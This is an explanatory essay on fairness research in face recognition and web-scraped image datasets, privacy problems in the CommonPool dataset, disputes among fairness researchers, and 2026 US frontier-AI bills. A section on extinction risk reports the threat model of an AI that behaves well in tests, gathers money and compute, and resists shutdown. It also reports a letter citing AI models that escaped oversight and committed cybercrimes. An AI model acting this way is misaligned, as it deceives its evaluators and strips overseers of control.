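After Buolamwini and Gebru's study, companies announced that they had collected more varied faces, and their systems' error rates for darker-skinned people fell. Face datasets were already vast; in *About Face*, Raji and Fried (2021) counted 145 million images of over 17 million people in more than 100 datasets. But it was unclear how the racial mix of the training data affected bias. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) found less bias after training only on African faces than after training on a balanced set.

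In *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023) asked whose pictures a hypothetical company should collect if it learns from an audit that its software does badly on some group and can afford one more round of data collection.

The researchers trained models to judge whether two photographs show the same person. They started each model on photographs of people from a single racial group. They then added people in steps, either from that group or from another, retrained the model and tested it on all four groups in the dataset. They repeated this with three datasets and three model designs. The largest dataset, BUPT, supplied 5,000 people per group, with 18 pictures of each person.

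They scored each model by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct matches against false ones. The AUC is the probability that the model rates two pictures of one person as more alike than two pictures of different people. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Adding pictures of people from any group to the training data improved the scores of every group. Adding pictures of the highest-scoring group widened the gaps between groups, even when the original training data had contained nobody from that group. Adding pictures of the lowest-scoring group narrowed the gaps and helped that group more than any other addition did.

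The group missing from the data is not always the one the model recognises least accurately. In BUPT, adding pictures labelled African or Caucasian improved results on Asian and Indian faces more than adding Asian and Indian pictures did. In VMER, a dataset with fewer people but more pictures of each, every group gained most from its own pictures. The researchers could not explain the difference. The difference also weakens BUPT's support for the rule about the lowest-scoring group, because the African group started with the lowest score in BUPT and its pictures improved results for every group.

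A company should therefore measure its software's performance on each group before collecting anything. The study is less informative about how large the benefit would be in a commercial product. Its models began with no pictures of most groups, whereas a real system usually has some. Clearview AI, a face-search company, has about 30 billion images. BUPT's racial labels came partly from nationality and partly from software. AUC also averages over every possible threshold for declaring a match, but the police would use only one, and two groups with equal AUC could have very different rates of false matches at that threshold.

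### What automated filtering removes

The makers of face datasets choose whom to include, whereas developers of image generators copy billions of pictures from the web and use another model to select which ones to keep. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), again including Morgenstern, examined how this automated selection affects the people in the data.

Morgenstern and colleagues studied CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images scraped from the web, which is part of the DataComp research benchmark. Developers usually filter such datasets with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits its image, and keep the highest-scoring pairs. Developers used similar filtering to build the LAION datasets, which were used in training Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, although OpenAI had described any deployed use of CLIP as out of scope.

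Hong and colleagues applied the filter to 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30 per cent. CommonPool does not record who is in the pictures, so they inferred this from words in the captions, the websites' locations and face-analysis software. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms. In a sample, 35.5 per cent of captions were in English and 48 per cent of those passed, so English would account for about 57 per cent of the captions kept.

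For gender, the team ran Amazon's Rekognition software on about 11,000 images that each showed one face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42 per cent before filtering and by 64 per cent afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, in which a group that is already smaller loses a larger share of its data.

The pattern had exceptions. A second method sorted the faces by race and put two-thirds in the White group. These faces passed less often than those in the Black and Latino groups, and only Asian faces passed less often still. Captions mentioning a woman or women passed 61 per cent of the time, twice the overall rate, even though pictures of women passed less often than pictures of men. Some of the differences may also come from the websites, since some describe their pictures more carefully than others. The study did not train a model on the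 filtered data, so harm to later models is a reasonable but untested inference.

The paper's firmest conclusion is that the filter's designers judged "quality" by test scores. They chose the filter because it improved results on tests that mostly involve recognising objects, and they did not measure fair representation. Hong and colleagues ask designers to justify such choices, test filters for bias and let outsiders audit them.

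Among about 400,000 pairs, the team also found 211 sexually explicit captions that an earlier safety filter had missed, which implies nearly 7 million in the whole dataset.

### Identity documents and résumés in CommonPool

The next audit, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined personal information left in the CommonPool dataset. For this paper, first posted in 2025 and published in 2026, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) brought in co-authors from the University of Washington's law school. The paper lists Morgenstern as affiliated with both the university and Amazon's cloud AI division. The team downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of CommonPool in April 2025, so each item they found represents about a thousand in the full dataset. Software flagged possible personal information, and people then checked it because many of the flags were false.

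They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports and social security numbers. Some captions paired a person's full name with their religion, race or sexual orientation. They also found a child's passport and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition.

The estimates are cautious. For résumés, a keyword search produced 3,634 images, of which 805 showed legible résumés or cover letters that were not obviously fake. The researchers counted a document only if they could find the person online and match at least three details, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. That left 168, from which they estimated about 168,000 in all of CommonPool, with a margin of error from 136,000 to 200,000. The paper's headline figure, "at least 136,000", is the bottom of that range. Some of the résumés included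 the applicant's disability, criminal record or children's birth dates.

CommonPool's makers had tried to protect people by blurring faces, though users can turn the blurring off. In a random 100,000 images, Hong and colleagues found 854 with real human faces where the blurring software had detected none, which implies at least 100 million such images in the full dataset. Most of these faces were under 400 square pixels, and the people would be hard to identify from the face alone.

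The makers had also published a datasheet warning that the dataset was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. They intended the dataset for research, but its licence allows commercial use, and people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times.

People who want their pictures removed have few options. CommonPool is a list of links, so deleting a picture from a website keeps it from later users of the list but not from those who already have a copy. Pictures also get copied to other sites. The team traced a military document with a social security number to a social media account in the owner's name, and found that CommonPool had taken it from a different site.

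The legal question is whether putting something online makes it free to use. European law protects personal data even when it is public, whereas California and Oregon exempt much "publicly available" information. Hong and colleagues want lawmakers to narrow what counts as publicly available and limit indiscriminate scraping. Someone who posts a résumé to find a job has not agreed to its use in training a model. Most of the résumés that the team could date were online before 2022, and few people could have foreseen this use then. Morgenstern's known press comments date from 2018 and 2019, so these views belong to the paper's six authors jointly.

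### Representation and consent

The two studies of CommonPool support conflicting conclusions about filtering images. One example from the audit, with details changed to protect those involved, is a news photograph whose caption names a high school student at a queer event. The 2024 study's reasoning implies that filtering out such pictures makes an under-represented group less visible, while the later audit's implies that keeping this one exposes a student who spoke to a newspaper but never agreed to appear in training data.

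In 2020, Learned-Miller and colleagues asked how anyone could build a face benchmark that was both useful and respectful of privacy, and left the question open. They considered using artificial faces, but the software that generates them must learn from real ones. In 2023, Hong and colleagues warned that collecting more data on marginalised people can violate their privacy and feed surveillance, and advised developers to weigh those harms first. Their own experiments used face datasets that other researchers had assembled largely from online pictures of celebrities. The 2024 recommendations for fairer filters apply if developers keep building datasets from the web, and the later audit challenges that practice directly. Over these years, the emphasis moved from improving the data to asking whether anyone should have collected it.

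Measuring the problem involves some of the same intrusion. The 2024 team ran face-analysis software on images of people who had not agreed to it, to find out whom a filter removes. Researchers on the audit read strangers' résumés and looked those people up online. Their university's ethics board did not regard this as research on human subjects. The team still kept the images on a secure server and altered the published examples so that nobody could trace them.

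The 2023 results suggest a partial alternative to scraping. If pictures of the worst-served group help that group most, a developer could ask a fairly small number of people for permission to use their pictures. This might work for face matching, but it would not supply the billions of images that developers use to train image generators. The requests would also go to people with good reason to be wary. The white paper cites a 2019 case in which Google suspended face-data collection for a new phone after reports that it had targeted homeless Black people.

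## Comparison with other fairness researchers and the AI safety debate

Suppose a bank finds that its software rejects creditworthy Black applicants twice as often as creditworthy white ones. Fairness researchers disagree about what should happen next. Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth favour changing the algorithm. Sharad Goel warns that a gap in error rates may not show discrimination, and that closing it can do harm. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru have tended to publicise such failures and question whether anyone should use the system. Morgenstern has written papers with all of them except Goel, but co-authors often disagree, so only Morgenstern's own words and signed papers count here as evidence of Morgenstern's views.

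### Building fairness into the algorithm

Kearns and Roth, both at the University of Pennsylvania, helped write the 2016 lending rule and later explained their approach to general readers in *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019). In an interview about the book, Carnegie Council's *Designing an Ethical Algorithm, with Michael Kearns* (2019), Kearns traced much algorithmic discrimination to the goals developers set. They usually train a model to be as accurate as possible, and it will discriminate if doing so gains one per cent of accuracy. Leaving race out of the data doesn't prevent this, because other facts, such as an applicant's ZIP code, can stand in for it. His remedy was to choose a precise definition of fairness and make the model satisfy it. He thought choosing the definition was the hard part and writing the code was often fairly straightforward.

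Making a model fairer usually means giving up some accuracy. In one of Kearns's examples, white people make up 75 per cent of the training data for a face recognition system. Suppose one model is right about 96 per cent of white people and 80 per cent of Black people, while another is right about 91 per cent of each. Their overall scores are 92 and 91 per cent, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will pick the first. Choosing the second lowers accuracy by one point overall and five points for white people, but raises it by eleven points for Black people. Kearns said that developers could instead collect more pictures of Black people or train a separate model for each group, and that both would cost money. A 2023 face recognition paper that Morgenstern co-wrote complicates the first suggestion, because in one dataset a group's own pictures were not always the ones that helped it most.

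A fairness constraint protects only the groups specified in it. If a bank equalises wrongful refusals between Black and white applicants, its model may make up the lost accuracy by discriminating against women. Kearns also acknowledged that a small number of specialists choose the definitions of fairness, and wanted surveys to find out whether the public agrees with their choices.

Kearns also did not think better code was enough. If racist policing produces the arrest records, a model trained on them will send more police to the same streets, and no algorithm can fix the racism. Kearns wanted new laws for automated decisions and wanted regulators to hire computer scientists with doctorates.

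### Goel's objection to common fairness measures

Goel, a computer scientist at Harvard, has questioned the definitions themselves. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Goel and four co-authors studied defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared ways of deciding whom to detain before trial, including detaining the 30 per cent with the highest estimated risk, whatever their race, and detaining equal shares of each racial group. They estimated that the second would raise violent crime by 9 per cent and that 17 per cent of the people it detained would be low-risk. Those figures treat a new arrest as a sign of a new crime, which is doubtful where police watch some groups more closely than others.

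Equal error rates can mislead in a different way. Suppose a court handles 100 defendants from one group. Sixty of them would commit no further crime, but the court detains 15 of those 60. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless defendants it detains, is 25 per cent. The police then arrest 40 more harmless people from the same group for trivial offences, and the court releases them all. The rate falls to 15 per cent, because the court has now detained 15 of 100 harmless defendants. By this measure the court has become fairer to the group, although it still detains the same 15 people and the police have arrested 40 more.

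Ignoring group membership can also harm the people it is meant to protect. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Sam Corbett-Davies and Goel noted that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. A score that ignores sex therefore overstates women's risk, and judges who rely on it will detain women they should release. Corbett-Davies and Goel preferred to estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. This approach depends on trustworthy records of outcomes, and they recognised biased records as a serious obstacle. Under their approach, the bank would check whether its repayment predictions are equally reliable for both groups before adjusting any error rates.

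### Public audits and limits on use

Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit of sex-classification software, which named the companies it tested, found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent for that group. The comparison suggests that publicity led companies to fix what outsiders had measured, though it isn't a controlled experiment.

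In 2019 Buolamwini urged Congress to halt police use of face recognition, and in June 2020 Gebru told the *New York Times* that it should be banned for the time being. Neither Kearns's constraint nor Goel's accurate estimate addresses the objection to surveillance, because a system that recognises everyone equally well can still be used to track them. The objection is weaker for the bank, because it must decide somehow who gets a loan, and the alternative to an automated decision may be a prejudiced loan officer.

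### Morgenstern's position

Most of Morgenstern's technical papers take the approach of building fairness in. Morgenstern lists one from 2020 on equalising error rates when the information about who belongs to which group is unreliable, and one from 2023, written with Kearns, Roth and others, on predictions that users can later adjust to meet a range of fairness requirements. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2022) aims instead to make the model as accurate as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Requiring equal accuracy would mean choosing a model that is right 80 per cent of the time for both groups over one that is right 82 per cent of the time for one group and 95 per cent for the other. The min-max rule selects the second model, which is more accurate for both groups.

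Some of Morgenstern's papers make points similar to Goel's. The 2016 paper had already objected to equal approval rates. In 2021 Morgenstern and four co-authors studied audits in which the auditor doesn't know people's race or sex and uses a second model to guess them. They found that the more accurate model doesn't always give the better estimate of bias. This warning about measurement is narrower than Goel's. Morgenstern's known press comments do not address whether error rates are the right thing to compare.

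Morgenstern and Kearns differ more in their public comments than in their papers. In 2019 Kearns called it "fashionable and expedient to blame algorithms" when the cause may be more complicated. Earlier that year Morgenstern had complained about developers who blame history or their training data. The remarks are compatible, since Kearns also held designers responsible for what they tell a model to do. But Kearns was defending algorithms against careless critics, while Morgenstern was criticising developers for making excuses.

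Morgenstern and Buolamwini both signed the 2020 call for a federal office to regulate face recognition. Morgenstern also signed a 2019 report on competition among digital platforms, which proposed a specialist regulator for them. Both proposals would limit companies' power, but neither amounts to support for a ban on police face recognition, which the federal office could have licensed.

### Present harms and extinction risk

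AI safety researchers worry about systems that become more capable than people at most tasks, including the design of better AI. Developers shape such a system's goals through training rather than writing them directly, and training may produce goals that nobody intended. A system with the wrong goals might behave well in tests, then acquire money and computing power and resist attempts to switch it off. People could also use such systems to make weapons. In the worst case, humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) put this danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

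Two months before that statement, another open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models by Gebru, Emily Bender and others. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied that they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, but that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. They blamed those harms on the companies that build and use the systems, and wanted regulation to hold the companies accountable. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a similar complaint in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, saying that the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in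 the here and now".

That June, the main conference on fairness in computing published a statement on AI harms and policy. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, more than 150 people signed it, including two former White House advisers.

Others think the concerns support each other. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in *Time* in August 2023 that governments could deal with both, and that holding AI companies to account would help with each. A company that has to let outsiders test its model for dangerous abilities, for example, would find it harder to refuse a test for bias.

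This disagreement is partly about whether worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025 as *Existential Risk Narratives about Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. This is good evidence against such a trade-off among the public. But Gebru and Myers West were at least as concerned with lawmakers and regulators, who have less time, and the experiments did not test those groups.

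Since then each side has continued to organise. In March 2025 researchers published *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, an open letter calling on governments to identify and reduce these harms. Hendrix (2025), in *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, counted more than 200 signatures and noted that the Trump administration was withdrawing protections against biased AI. Later that year the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

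By September 2026, consumer groups were signing AI safety letters. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and others in a letter asking the Senate for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. They cited AI models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. These incidents make it harder to defend Myers West's 2023 description of such risks as "hypothetical". The two camps can evidently want the same law, but the letter does not mention discrimination, and the alliance doesn't show that such a law would help people whom a lender or an employer treats unfairly.

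Kearns said in 2019 that "Aaron and I are not fearful of the singularity", meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence, and that people remained in control of algorithms. There is no known comparable statement by Morgenstern. The papers and white papers on Morgenstern's website do not deal with extinction risk, a pause in AI development or the most advanced models, although a publication list would not show which open letters Morgenstern may have signed.

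### The 2026 bills and approval by intended use

In late 2026 members of Congress put forward three proposals to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. The proposals resemble the federal office that Learned-Miller and colleagues proposed for face recognition, but the sponsors' summaries of the FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills do not mention that office, and the resemblance could simply come from the way the United States regulates other risky products.

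| Proposal | What triggers review | Who tests | Who must make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition office (2020) | The product's intended use | The manufacturer, whose results go to an expert panel | The manufacturer, before sale |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Computing power used in training, and the developer's size | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, to justify a block |
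| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent verifiers | The developer, who needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Deployment, even inside the company | Government evaluators based at the company | The developer must meet federal standards, and the Secretary decides whether to block |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published triggers. The July version, which sponsors have since revised, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the strictest duties would apply to developers with revenues above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Police face-matching software takes far less computing power to train, so it would not be reviewed even if it led officers to arrest many innocent people.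 The 2020 proposal would put the same software in its highest risk class.

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The face recognition proposal would keep the product off the market in that case. The July FRONTIER text requires large developers to publish safety plans and undergo audits, but a model can go on sale unless the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer can then demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding.

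Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to the 2020 scheme because developers would need approval before release. A framework that Senator Maria Cantwell published in October is also closer, since no covered model could be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met federal standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act has a Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, who said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies should be able "to show they've done their homework" before wide use. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, which Hashim considers the act's biggest problem.

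The biggest difference is over which harms count. The University of Massachusetts' *Researchers call for new federal authority to regulate facial recognition tech* listed profiling, loss of privacy and surveillance as the dangers behind the 2020 proposal. The July FRONTIER text defines a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. If the bank in the opening example used a frontier model to judge applicants, the bill would cover the model, but unfairly refusing loans to a million people would not count towards blocking the model. The SAFE AI draft might cover smaller harms, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Cantwell's framework also includes human oversight of "consequential AI" among its six principles.

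Approval by intended use is harder to apply to frontier models than to face-matching products. The maker of a face-matching product can specify and test its few uses, but people use a frontier model for everything from homework to hacking, and no developer could seek approval for each use. Some dangers, such as a model escaping from a test, can also arise before the model has any intended use. Checking the model before release and each important use afterwards would cover more than either check alone. The July FRONTIER text allows this because it expressly preserves state laws on how people deploy and use AI.
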